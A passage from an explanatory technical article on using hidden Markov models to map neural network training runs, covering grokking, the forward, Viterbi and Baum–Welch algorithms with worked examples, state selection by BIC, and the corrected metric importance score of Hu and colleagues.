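# Hidden Markov models of neural network training runs

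## Training runs as time series, and what a hidden Markov model is

A neural network begins training with random weights, and an optimiser then adjusts them over thousands or millions of small steps until the network performs its task. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a statistical model of sequences. It describes a system that moves among a few unobserved states, each of which produces its own typical range of measurements. Statisticians developed HMMs in the 1960s, and engineers and biologists have since used them to analyse speech, handwriting and DNA. Since 2023, a few researchers have trained the same network many times, recorded summary numbers at intervals during each run, and fitted an HMM to the records. The fitted model assigns each recorded moment to one of a few states, showing which states each run passed through and in what order.

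A training run is recorded as a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network's weights at different points in training. Even the small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained on arithmetic in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had about 400,000 weights outside its embeddings. That is too many for a person to follow, and too many for an HMM, whose parameter count would grow with the square of the number of weights. The researcher therefore summarizes each checkpoint with a few metrics. A metric is one number computed from a checkpoint, such as the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and measures how far the weights lie from zero. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 14 metrics. If $w_t$ is the checkpoint at time $t$ and $f_1, \dots, f_d$ are the metrics, the observation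 at time $t$ is the vector $z_t = (f_1(w_t), \dots, f_d(w_t))$, and the sequence $z_1, \dots, z_T$ is the run's trajectory.

Two runs of the same code can differ because some choices in training are random, mainly the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A seed is the number that fixes these choices for a run. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested the two sources of randomness separately on a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of random bits, and the correct answer depends on whether a few particular bits, which the network has to discover, contain an even or odd number of ones. Many runs that started from the same initial weights but received different random batches of data took roughly the same time to succeed. Runs from different initial weights took very different times, so most of the variation in training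 time on this task came from the initial weights.

The usual record of a run is its loss curve. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's predictions are, and it can miss a good deal of what happens in training. On sparse parity, the loss stays flat for most of the run and then drops. A theoretical analysis by Barak and colleagues indicates that gradient descent strengthens the correct bits throughout this plateau, although neither loss nor error reflects it. Their experiments also give evidence that the optimiser is not searching blindly. A blind search would be most likely to succeed on its first try, but they saw no early successes in a million random trials. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, by Gopalani and Hu, reports similar hidden progress in shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the model often builds a partial solution while its outputs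 repeat themselves and its internal representations collapse towards one another.

Runs can also differ in ways the loss curve doesn't show. Hu and colleagues looked at five language models trained from different seeds. The loss fell at about the same rate in all five, but the average weight initially rose in some runs and fell in others.

### Grokking and phase transitions

Grokking is generalisation that comes long after the network has fitted its training data. In the best-known run from Power and colleagues, who first reported it, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and had to fill in the rest. It got the training half almost perfectly right in under 1,000 optimisation steps, but showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get that half right. Smaller training sets lengthen the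 delay. On a related task, with around 25 to 30% of the table available, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. In their explanation, training loss and test loss depend on the weight norm in different ways, so a network can have a norm that gives low training loss but high test loss.

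In this literature, a phase transition is a sharp and lasting change in a network's loss or accuracy during training, which is a looser use of the term than in physics. Hu and colleagues define it as a period that contains an inflection in the loss (the curve switches from bending one way to bending the other) with no later return to chance performance. Even a gentle S-shaped decline has an inflection, so in practice researchers judge by eye whether the change is sharp. A grokking run has two phase transitions in this sense. The training loss falls to near zero as the network memorises, and much later the validation loss falls as it generalises. Whether a transition occurs doesn't depend on the task alone. Most of the networks that Barak and colleagues trained on sparse parity showed a long plateau and then a rapid fall in error, but two of the wider ones, with polynomial activation functions,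 improved steadily from the start.

### Progress measures, and an automatic alternative

If the loss doesn't show what happens during a plateau, one remedy is to plot a *progress measure*, a quantity that improves smoothly before the sudden change in behaviour. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to work on sparse parity by Barak and colleagues.

Finding one can take a lot of work, as Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed for addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It fitted those pairs quickly but generalised only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). When they analysed the trained network, they found that it placed each number on a circle at each of five frequencies, and added two numbers by composing rotations. Deleting those frequencies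 reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues needed this knowledge to define their two measures. The restricted loss is the loss after deleting every frequency except the key ones, and the excluded loss is the loss after deleting only the key ones. Both change continuously before test accuracy jumps. They used these measures to split training into memorisation, circuit formation (when the network builds the rotation mechanism) and cleanup (when weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, removes what the network had memorised). Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the mechanism already exists.

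*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, describes the same sequence as typical: researchers analyse the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it and then score the earlier checkpoints. It names grokking as the controlled setting where the tool has been demonstrated most completely. The approach is limited because researchers must understand the finished network before they can trace how it developed, and for most networks nobody has that understanding.

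Michael Hu, Angelica Chen, Naomi Saphra and Kyunghyun Cho looked for a way around this. Three of the four had also worked on a study of syntax learning, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, which argues that some insights into a model's behaviour may be available only to those who watch it train. In a 2023 workshop abstract, *Latent State Transitions in Training Dynamics*, Hu, Chen and colleagues called for an "automated and principled framework" to tie phase transitions to changes inside the network, and proposed the HMM. Their workshop poster, *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, adds a second aim, to understand random variation between runs. Hu and colleagues published the full paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2023. They compute a variety of generic metrics, rather than picking one by insight, and use an unsupervised model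 to find the structure.

Hu and colleagues offer the HMM as a complement to progress measures found by hand, which seems right. Nanda and colleagues used deletion experiments to tie their measures to what the network computes. An HMM state is a region of weight statistics where runs spend time, and one can't tell from the fit alone what the network is computing there. Hu and colleagues chose a model with discrete states because earlier studies, including Nanda's, had found that learning can go through a few distinct stages. That choice is an assumption, since an HMM will divide any trajectory into discrete pieces, even one that changes smoothly.

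### The model

*Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) builds the HMM from the Markov chain, a system that moves among a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities. In an HMM the states are hidden, and we see only an observation that each state produces. For training runs, the observation is the vector of metrics $z_t$, and the latent state $s_t$ is a label from 1 to $K$ that the model infers for the checkpoint.

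Three sets of numbers specify the model. The initial distribution $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_k$ that a run starts in state $k$. The transition matrix $A$ holds the probabilities $a_{jk}$ of going from state $j$ at one checkpoint to state $k$ at the next, so that each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entry $a_{kk}$ is the chance of staying put. The emission distributions describe the metric values to expect in each state. Here they are Gaussian, that is, bell-shaped:

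$$b_k(z_t) = p(z_t \mid s_t = k) = \mathcal{N}(z_t;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

The mean $\mu_k$ is the typical metric vector in state $k$. The covariance $\Sigma_k$ describes how much each metric varies around its mean and which metrics rise and fall together.

Two assumptions keep the model simple. The next state depends only on the current one, and the observation depends only on the state that produced it:

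$$p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})$$

$$p(z_t \mid \text{all other states and observations}) = p(z_t \mid s_t)$$

Together they give the probability of a whole run, states and metrics at once, as one long product:

$$p(z_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) = \pi_{s_1} b_{s_1}(z_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} a_{s_{t-1} s_t}\, b_{s_t}(z_t)$$

Neither assumption holds exactly for a real training run. Under the second, the metrics at neighbouring checkpoints in the same state are independent draws around a fixed mean. But a real weight norm drifts, and its value at one checkpoint strongly predicts its value at the next. The HMM approximates this drift as a series of jumps between fixed means.

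### Three algorithms

Jurafsky and Martin divide the subject into three problems: computing how probable the observations are under a given model, finding the states that best explain them, and learning the model's parameters. This division goes back to tutorials of the 1960s.

The forward algorithm solves the first. Summing the long product over every possible state sequence is hopeless, since six states and 100 checkpoints already allow about $10^{77}$ sequences. The algorithm instead moves through the run once and keeps a single number per state, $\alpha_t(k) = p(z_1, \dots, z_t, s_t = k)$, the combined probability of everything observed so far and of being in state $k$ now:

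$$\alpha_1(k) = \pi_k b_k(z_1), \qquad \alpha_t(k) = b_k(z_t) \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_{t-1}(j)\, a_{jk}$$

The number of operations it needs grows as $K^2 T$, which is a few thousand in the same case. The sum of $\alpha_T(k)$ over all states is the likelihood of the run. Dividing $\alpha_t(k)$ by its sum over all states gives the filtered probability $p(s_t = k \mid z_{1:t})$, the chance that the run is in state $k$ at time $t$ given only the checkpoints up to time $t$.

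The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of states. It has the same shape, with a maximum in place of the sum:

$$v_1(k) = \pi_k b_k(z_1), \qquad v_t(k) = b_k(z_t) \max_{j}\, v_{t-1}(j)\, a_{jk}$$

At every step it also stores which previous state $j$ gave the maximum. At the end it takes the state with the largest $v_T$ and follows the stored pointers back to the first checkpoint.

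Baum–Welch learns the parameters. It begins with a guess at $\pi$, $A$, the means and the covariances, and alternates two steps. In the first it runs the forward algorithm and a mirror-image backward pass, which computes $\beta_t(k) = p(z_{t+1}, \dots, z_T \mid s_t = k)$. Multiplying the two gives the smoothed probability of each state, this time in the light of the whole run:

$$\gamma_t(k) = p(s_t = k \mid z_{1:T}) = \frac{\alpha_t(k)\,\beta_t(k)}{\sum_j \alpha_t(j)\,\beta_t(j)}$$

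In the second step it re-estimates every parameter as a weighted average. The new mean of a state, for instance, is the average of all observations, each weighted by its probability of belonging to that state:

$$\mu_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_t \gamma_t(k)\, z_t}{\sum_t \gamma_t(k)}$$

The new $a_{jk}$ is the expected number of moves from $j$ to $k$ divided by the expected number of all moves from $j$, counting a stay in $j$ as a move from $j$ to itself. With many runs, we sum each of these two counts over all runs before dividing. No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure stops at a local maximum, so a different first guess may lead to a different set of states.

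### A worked example

A simple example has one metric and two hidden states. The metric has mean 0 in the low state and mean 2 in the high state, with variance 1 in both. A run is equally likely to start in either state, and at each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9. The metric's values at four checkpoints are 0.1, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.1.

Each value $x$ affects the probability of the high state through the ratio of its Gaussian density in the high state to its density in the low state. This ratio simplifies to $e^{2x-2}$, which is 0.165, 0.247, 1.492 and 9.025 for the four values. At the first checkpoint the odds of high against low are $1 \times 0.165$, so the filtered probability of the high state is $0.165/1.165 = 0.142$. Before the second value arrives, the probability of the high state is $0.9 \times 0.142 + 0.1 \times 0.858 = 0.213$, or odds of 0.271. Multiplying these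 odds by 0.247 gives new odds of 0.067, or a filtered probability of 0.063. The same calculation gives the probabilities at the remaining two checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Value | Density ratio, high to low | High state, before the value | High state, filtered | High state, smoothed | Viterbi path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.500 | 0.142 | 0.139 | low |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.247 | 0.213 | 0.063 | 0.209 | low |
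| 3 | 1.2 | 1.492 | 0.150 | 0.209 | 0.546 | high |
| 4 | 2.1 | 9.025 | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | high |

There are only 16 possible paths, so we can find the Viterbi path by comparing their weights. A path's weight is the product of its transition probabilities and the density ratios at the checkpoints it assigns to the high state (all other factors are the same for every path). Staying low throughout has weight $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Switching to high at the last checkpoint has weight $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 9.025 = 0.731$, and switching one checkpoint earlier has weight $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1.492 \times 9.025 = 1.091$. Switching at the second checkpoint gives 0.269, and staying high throughout gives 0.400. The other eleven paths all have weights below 0.03, so the Viterbi path is low, low, high, high.

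The two methods give different labels for the third checkpoint. The filter gives the high state a probability of only 0.21 there, because 1.2 is barely closer to 2 than to 0 and the earlier values fit the low state. Viterbi labels it high because it also uses the fourth value, and the run has to switch states once somewhere. The smoothed probability of the high state is 0.55, so the two states are almost equally likely, and the path Viterbi chooses has only about a third of the total probability. A label at the border between two states can therefore depend on the decoding rule. Hu and colleagues name Baum–Welch for the fitting and the forward algorithm for the state probabilities, but they don't name the rule behind their labels.

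One round of Baum–Welch on these four values would move the two means from 0 and 2 to 0.58 and 1.41. The means move closer together because it is uncertain which state each checkpoint belongs to. Four checkpoints are also very little data, and real fits use dozens of runs.

### Choosing the number of states

Baum–Welch needs to know $K$ in advance. Likelihood on the fitted runs can't settle it, since an extra state can always improve the fit a little. The standard remedy is a score that charges for parameters, and Hu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

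$$\text{BIC} = p \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the fitted model, $p$ the number of free parameters and $n$ the number of observations. The model with the lowest score is chosen. The Akaike information criterion, an older alternative, adds a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of $\ln n$, so BIC penalizes parameters more heavily when there are eight or more observations. Hu and colleagues prefer BIC because the heavier penalty favors models with fewer states, which are easier to interpret.

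How heavy the charge is depends on the number of metrics. With $d$ metrics and unrestricted covariance matrices, a $K$-state model has

$$p = (K-1) + K(K-1) + Kd + \frac{K\,d(d+1)}{2}$$

free parameters, for the initial distribution, the transitions, the means and the covariances in turn. For 14 metrics, going from five states to six raises $p$ from 619 to 749. Suppose there are 40 runs with 100 checkpoints each. The sixth state then has to raise the log-likelihood by about 540 to pay for itself, against 130 under the Akaike criterion.

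The $n$ in the formula is somewhat questionable, though, because it counts 4,000 checkpoints as 4,000 separate pieces of evidence, when neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. Saving checkpoints twice as often would roughly double the gain in log-likelihood from an extra state but hardly change the penalty for it, so BIC would tend to pick more states for the same runs.

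## From checkpoints to a training map

Researchers fit the hidden Markov model with the standard Baum–Welch algorithm. They make most of the choices that shape a training map before fitting, when they decide which numbers to compute from each checkpoint and how to scale them, or afterward, when they turn the fitted model into a diagram.

### Metrics instead of weights

Hu and colleagues say they don't use raw weights because the parameter count would grow with the square of the number of weights. That is true only for full covariance matrices. A full matrix has a number for every pair of weights, or about 80 billion per latent state for 400,000 weights. A diagonal matrix, which keeps each weight's variance and ignores how weights vary together, would need only 400,000.

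A better reason to avoid raw weights is that they are hard to compare between runs. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes. Two seeds can therefore reach the same solution with weights that don't match up anywhere, and the states of an HMM fitted to those weights would probably separate runs instead of stages of training. A norm or a variance doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

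Hu, Jain and colleagues (2025) restated the method in *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, a tutorial for the machine-learning conference ICLR. They also reject principal component analysis (PCA) of the weights because, they say, weights usually have too many dimensions. PCA is a standard way to replace many correlated numbers with a few combinations that capture most of the variation. Their objection seems too pessimistic for a small network, since PCA on a few thousand checkpoints needs only the inner product of each pair of checkpoints. But PCA would have the same problem with the order of the neurons. They describe the metrics as a dimensionality reduction made by hand, so the HMM can't detect a change in the network that none of the chosen metrics reflects.

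### The 14 metrics

Hu and colleagues chose nine metrics for how the weights and biases are spread out, and five for the function each layer computes. (A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted input.) In the table, the network has $M$ weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_M$, and the sums over $i$ and $j$ include all entries of a matrix.

| Group | Metric | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | $L_1$ norm | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_{ij} \lvert W_{m,ij} \rvert$ |
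| Spread | $L_2$ norm | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sqrt{\sum_{ij} W_{m,ij}^2}$ |
| Spread | $L_1/L_2$ | the ratio of the two norms in each matrix, averaged over matrices |
| Spread | $\mu(w)$, median$(w)$, $\sigma(w)$ | mean, median and variance of all weights |
| Spread | $\mu(b)$, median$(b)$, $\sigma(b)$ | mean, median and variance of all biases |
| Function | trace | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{tr}(W_m)$, where tr adds up the diagonal entries |
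| Function | $\lambda_{\max}$ | the largest singular value of each matrix (its spectral norm), averaged over matrices |
| Function | trace$/\lambda_{\max}$ | the ratio of trace to spectral norm in each matrix, averaged over matrices |
| Function | $\mu(\lambda)$, $\sigma(\lambda)$ | mean and variance of the singular values |

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for a variance here, not a standard deviation. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches its inputs. The input vectors of length 1 form a sphere, which a layer's weight matrix turns into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The largest singular value is the most the matrix can stretch any input.

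The ratio $L_1/L_2$ measures sparsity, and a lower value means the magnitude is concentrated in fewer weights. The lists (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both have an $L_2$ norm of 5. Their $L_1$ norms are 5 and 10, so the ratio is 1 for the first list, which is as sparse as a list can be, and 2 for the second.

Hu and colleagues' printed formula for the $L_2$ norm takes the square root of each squared weight before summing, which gives the $L_1$ norm again. This is presumably a misprint, because their results list different changes for the two norms. The table above gives the usual definition.

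The trace is an odd choice for this purpose because it, like its ratio to the spectral norm, depends on the arbitrary order of the neurons. If a matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), swapping them lowers the trace from 4 to 0 but leaves the norms and the singular values, 3 and 1, unchanged. The order of the neurons stays fixed within a run, so a rise in the trace is a real change, but it doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in two different runs.

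Many of the other metrics overlap. The average of the squared weights equals their variance plus the square of their mean, and the mean is usually close to zero, so $\sigma(w)$ and the $L_2$ norm carry almost the same information. The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the square of its $L_2$ norm, so $\mu(\lambda)$, $\sigma(\lambda)$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are also related to the norm. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but recommend a varied set so that the model can capture interactions between metrics. The drawback is that about half of the 14 metrics change at once when the weights simply grow or shrink.

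Calculating every singular value at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute for large models, so Hu and colleagues suggest approximations, such as algorithms that process a matrix in a stream, or a smaller "sketch" that preserves its main properties.

Their metrics exclude the embedding matrix, which turns each input symbol into a vector, and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals and has a few weights of its own. They leave these out because they mainly want to follow changes in the function that the network represents. This is a little awkward for modular addition, because the embedding matrix in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed places each number on its circles. The metrics therefore omit part of the mechanism that produces grokking.

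Loss and accuracy are not among the metrics either, which strengthens the design. If loss were an input, a state boundary where the loss falls would be expected. Because it is not, a boundary there is some evidence that the weights and the behaviour changed together. In the 2025 tutorial, the HMM used weight metrics alone to divide a modular-addition run into three phases, which roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence in the loss curve. This is a single run on a task with an unusually dramatic transition. The authors chose it because a method that failed there would be unlikely to detect anything subtler.

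### Scaling within each run

The raw metrics have very different sizes. An $L_1$ norm may be in the thousands while the mean weight is a small fraction of 1. Hu and colleagues therefore convert each metric to a z-score:

$$\tilde z_t[i] = \frac{f_i(w_t) - m_i}{s_i}$$

Here $f_i(w_t)$ is the value of metric $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the metric's mean and standard deviation over the first 1,000 checkpoints of the same run, or over the whole run if it is shorter. This cap is meant to limit the influence of a run's length.

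Because each run is scaled by its own mean and standard deviation, differences in absolute level between runs disappear. If the $L_2$ norm goes through 10, 12, 14 and 12 in one run and through 100, 120, 140 and 120 in another, both become −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0, and the HMM receives identical values. A latent state with a "low" norm is therefore low only compared with the rest of that run. The scaling also uses checkpoints from later in the run, so a researcher can't produce quite the same labels while the run is still going.

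### Fitting, and how many states

In most of their experiments, Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks that differed only in the seed. They fitted the HMM to a random 80% of the runs (32) and held out the other eight. They repeated the fit with different numbers of latent states and kept the number with the lowest BIC on the held-out runs. This is stricter than usual and tends to select fewer states, because overfitting already lowers the likelihood of held-out runs and BIC adds a penalty for the parameters.

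The procedure selected six states for modular addition, sparse parity and MNIST (images of handwritten digits), five for the language models and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and three for a version of modular addition altered to train more stably. Every setting used the same 80–20 split, so the language models, with only five runs, had one held-out run.

Ordinary clustering can also sort checkpoints into groups, so Hu and colleagues compared the HMM with k-means, which groups checkpoints by similarity and ignores their order. K-means had the best BIC with 16 clusters in five of six settings, apparently the most they allowed, and with 10 in the sixth. They count this against k-means because each cluster means less when there are so many. But the comparison doesn't show that the HMM's advantage comes from using the time order. A k-means cluster is defined only by its centre,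 whereas an HMM state also has a covariance matrix and can stretch along the path of a run, so one elongated state may cover the same checkpoints as several round clusters. A Gaussian mixture model would have been a fairer baseline, since it has the covariances but not the transitions.

### Full or diagonal covariances

Hu and colleagues don't state whether they fitted full or diagonal covariance matrices. They assume full matrices in their formulas and in their argument against using raw weights. The best evidence for diagonal matrices comes from visualizing-training, a software package they later released for the method, whose worked example sets the covariance type to diagonal. That example is a small demonstration with four seeds and three metrics (the variance, $L_1$ norm and $L_2$ norm of the weights), so it doesn't settle which type they used for 40 seeds and 14 metrics. hmmlearn,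 a Python library for HMMs, offers both settings, and switching between them requires changing one word of code.

With 14 metrics, going from five states to six adds 130 parameters if the covariance matrices are full, but only 39 if they are diagonal. For 4,000 checkpoints, a sixth state with a diagonal matrix would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 160 to improve the BIC, instead of about 540, so extra states would be much easier to justify. A full matrix can also represent how the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms rise and fall together, so they count largely as one piece of evidence. A diagonal matrix treats them as independent within a state, so a change in the overall size of the weights counts several times.

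### Drawing and reading the map

A fitted HMM with six states has 30 possible transitions between different states, and Baum–Welch can leave a small probability on many of them. To get a readable diagram, Hu and colleagues assign a latent state to every checkpoint of every run and set to zero any transition that never occurs in those sequences. They draw each state as a circle and each remaining transition as an arrow.

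Suppose that three runs with six checkpoints each receive these labels:

| Run | Latent states in order |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| C | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Six transitions between different states are possible, and the runs make three of them. Runs A and B go from state 1 to 2 and then to 3, while run C goes directly from 1 to 3, so the map forks at state 1. If run C had also passed through state 2, the map would be linear.

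The state numbers are arbitrary. In the CIFAR-100 map, for example, every run goes through states 4, 1, 3, 2 and 0, in that order. A run can return to a state it has left, so the counts on the arrows out of a fork may add up to more than the number of runs. One run is enough to keep an arrow on the map, so it is worth checking how many runs took it. Arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 don't guarantee that any run went from 1 to 2 to 3, because the two arrows may come from different runs.

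The map also leaves out how long each run stayed in a state. In the example, run A spends two checkpoints in state 1 and run B spends three, but they take the same path. For questions about time, Hu and colleagues use a regression whose input is the bag of states, meaning the share of checkpoints that a run spends in each state.

Each arrow is labeled with the three most important metrics and the change in each, which is the difference between the two state means, $\mu_k - \mu_j$ for an arrow from $j$ to $k$. On the modular-addition map, the label on the arrow from state 1 to state 2 includes "$L_2$ ↓0.59", which means the average $L_2$ norm is 0.59 standard deviations lower in state 2 than in state 1. These averages are taken over all the fitted runs, so a particular run may change by a different amount when it moves between the states.

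Because each label is the difference between two fixed means, the labels along any route add up to the difference between its first and last states. The mean $L_2$ norms of states 2, 3 and 5 are 0.59, 1.68 and 2.08 below that of state 1. A run that takes the route 1, 5, 2, 3 therefore passes through states whose mean norm falls by 2.08, rises by 1.49, then falls by 1.09.

### The importance score

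A label that listed the changes in all 14 metrics would be unreadable, and some of those changes contribute little to the HMM's assignment of a checkpoint to the new state. Hu and colleagues therefore rank the metrics by how strongly a small change in each would affect the probability of the new state. From here on, $z_t$ stands for the scaled metrics.

The starting point is the filtered probability of state $k$. Bayes' rule splits its logarithm into three terms:

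$$\log p(s_t = k \mid z_{1:t}) = \log p(z_t \mid s_t = k) + \log p(s_t = k, z_{1:t-1}) - \log p(z_{1:t})$$

We want the derivative of each term with respect to the current metrics $z_t$. The first term is the log of a Gaussian density, and its derivative is

$$g_k = \Sigma_k^{-1}(\mu_k - z_t)$$

This vector points from the current observation towards the mean of state $k$, with the inverse covariance giving more weight to directions in which the state is narrow. The second term involves only earlier checkpoints, so its derivative is zero. The third term is the total probability of the observations, a sum over all the states that the run could be in:

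$$p(z_{1:t}) = \sum_h p(z_t \mid s_t = h)\, p(s_t = h, z_{1:t-1})$$

Differentiating its logarithm gives the average of the vectors $g_h$ over all states, weighted by the filtered probability $q_h = p(s_t = h \mid z_{1:t})$ of each. The importance score is the absolute value of the first derivative minus this average:

$$\left| \frac{\partial \log p(s_t = k \mid z_{1:t})}{\partial z_t} \right| = \left| g_k - \sum_h q_h\, g_h \right|$$

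The result is a vector with one entry per metric. The forward algorithm computes all the $q_h$. For a transition into state $k$, Hu and colleagues compute this vector for each run at the checkpoint where the run makes the transition, average the vectors over the runs, and report the three metrics with the largest entries.

We can apply the formula to the two states of the earlier worked example, which have means 0 and 2 and variance 1. If we give them equal prior weights and observe 1.2, the density ratio of 1.49 puts the posterior probability of the second state at about 0.60. The two vectors are single numbers here, $g_1 = 0 - 1.2 = -1.2$ and $g_2 = 2 - 1.2 = 0.8$. Their weighted average, $0.40 \times (-1.2) + 0.60 \times 0.8$, is almost zero, so subtracting it from $g_2$ gives a score of about 0.80. As a check, raising the observation by 0.1 increases the posterior from 0.60 to 0.65, a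 relative increase of about 8%, which is consistent with a derivative of 0.80.

The formula has a simpler form that shows its main quirk. Taking state $k$ out of the sum gives

$$\left| g_k - \sum_h q_h\, g_h \right| = (1 - q_k)\, \left| g_k - \bar g \right|$$

where $\bar g$ is the weighted average of $g_h$ over the *other* states. In the one-metric case the difference $g_2 - g_1$ is always 2, so the score is just $2(1 - q_2)$:

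| Observation | Posterior of the second state | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

As the posterior probability of a state approaches 1, the score goes to zero, because a small change in any metric barely changes that probability. A metric can therefore have a low score and still matter to the classification. At an observation of 3.0, for example, the metric is the only reason the second state is so probable.

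The factor $1 - q_k$ is the same for every metric, so it doesn't affect the ranking at a single checkpoint, but it does affect the average over runs. A run that enters the new state with a posterior of 0.60 has about 22 times the weight of an otherwise similar run that enters with 0.98. The ranking on an arrow therefore mostly reflects the runs that drifted across the border between two states, and reflects little of the runs that jumped. If the two groups crossed for different reasons, the label wouldn't show it. Dividing each run's vector by $1 - q_k$ before averaging would remove this imbalance, but could magnify rounding errors when the posterior is very close to 1.

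### The correction

Hu and colleagues changed their importance score before the paper was published. In the August 2023 version, they ranked the metrics for state $k$ by the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix, $\Sigma_k^{-1}[i,i]$. In the acknowledgements of the published version, they thank Nguyen Hung Quang for contacting them about "a significant error" and credit the new computation to a suggestion by Quang and Khoa Doan.

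They don't explain the error, but the differences between the two derivations show what went wrong. The earlier one changed a single metric slightly and differentiated the Gaussian log density. It kept the part of the derivative that depended on the size of the change and dropped the rest as a constant. But the dropped part contains the distance between the observation and the state's mean, which differs from metric to metric and affects the ranking. The remaining part was the curvature of the log density, which measures how narrow the state is along each metric. The earlier derivation also treated the contribution of the other states as fixed, although their densities change with $z_t$ too.

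Suppose there are two states and two uncorrelated metrics. The first metric has variance 0.01 and the same mean in both states. The second has variance 1, with a mean of 0 in one state and 2 in the other. Only the second metric can distinguish the states, but the old score is 100 for the first and 1 for the second, so it ranks the useless metric first. The corrected score for the first metric is zero.

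The effect on the published labels was milder than this example suggests. The table compares the top three metrics, in order, for nine transitions that appear in both the August and published versions. The last two rows come from image classifiers that Hu and colleagues trained without two standard stabilising components.

| Setting | Transition | August 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 1 → 3 | $L_2$, $\sigma(w)$, $L_1$ | $\sigma(w)$, $L_2$, $L_1$ |
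| Modular addition | 1 → 2 | $L_2$, $L_1$, $L_1/L_2$ | $L_2$, $L_1$, $\mu(\lambda)$ |
| Modular addition | 1 → 5 | $L_2$, $\sigma(w)$, $L_1$ | $L_2$, $L_1$, $\sigma(w)$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 → 1 | $L_2$, $L_1$, $\mu(\lambda)$ | $L_1$, $\mu(\lambda)$, $\sigma(\lambda)$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 → 3 | $L_1$, $L_2$, $\mu(\lambda)$ | $\mu(\lambda)$, $L_2$, $L_1$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 → 2 | $L_2$, $L_1$, $\mu(\lambda)$ | $L_2$, $\mu(\lambda)$, $\sigma(\lambda)$ |
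| CIFAR-100 | 2 → 0 | $L_2$, $\mu(\lambda)$, $L_1$ | $L_2$, $\mu(\lambda)$, $\sigma(w)$ |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 3 → 2 | $L_2$, $\mu(\lambda)$, $L_1$ | $\mu(\lambda)$, $L_1$, $L_1/L_2$ |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 3 → 1 | $\mu(\lambda)$, $L_2$, $L_1$ | $\mu(\lambda)$, $L_2$, $L_1$ |

The $L_2$ norm ranked first on seven of the nine transitions before the correction and on four after it. Several of the swaps are between metrics that nearly duplicate each other. On the modular-addition transition from 1 to 3, for instance, $\sigma(w)$ ranked above the $L_2$ norm after the correction, but both fell because the weights shrank, so the new order hardly changes the interpretation.

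The destabilised transition from 3 to 2 is the exception. The August label listed three metrics that had barely moved, falling by between 0.10 and 0.18 standard deviations. The corrected label includes the ratio $L_1/L_2$, which fell by 2.12. So the old method missed a large move towards sparser weights on the path that most of those runs took.

The correction didn't change the rest of the map. The transition counts for these forks and the regression results are the same in both versions because neither depends on the importance score. The size of a change and the number of runs an arrow represents are therefore stronger evidence than the order of the metrics in a label, especially when those metrics all measure the size of the weights.

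## Grokking: modular addition and sparse parities

Hu and colleagues used two grokking tasks to find out how phase transitions appear in a training map. The loss changes sharply twice in runs on these tasks, at memorisation and at generalisation, so the latent states can be compared with these changes.

### The two tasks

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and has to give the remainder of their sum after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and each network trained on 3,831 of them, or 30%. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and no layer normalisation. Hu and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, much stronger than usual. They copied this setup from Nanda and colleagues, except for the batch size. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set for every optimisation step,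 so an epoch was a single step. Hu and colleagues used batches of 2,048 pairs, which makes two steps per epoch, so epoch counts from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

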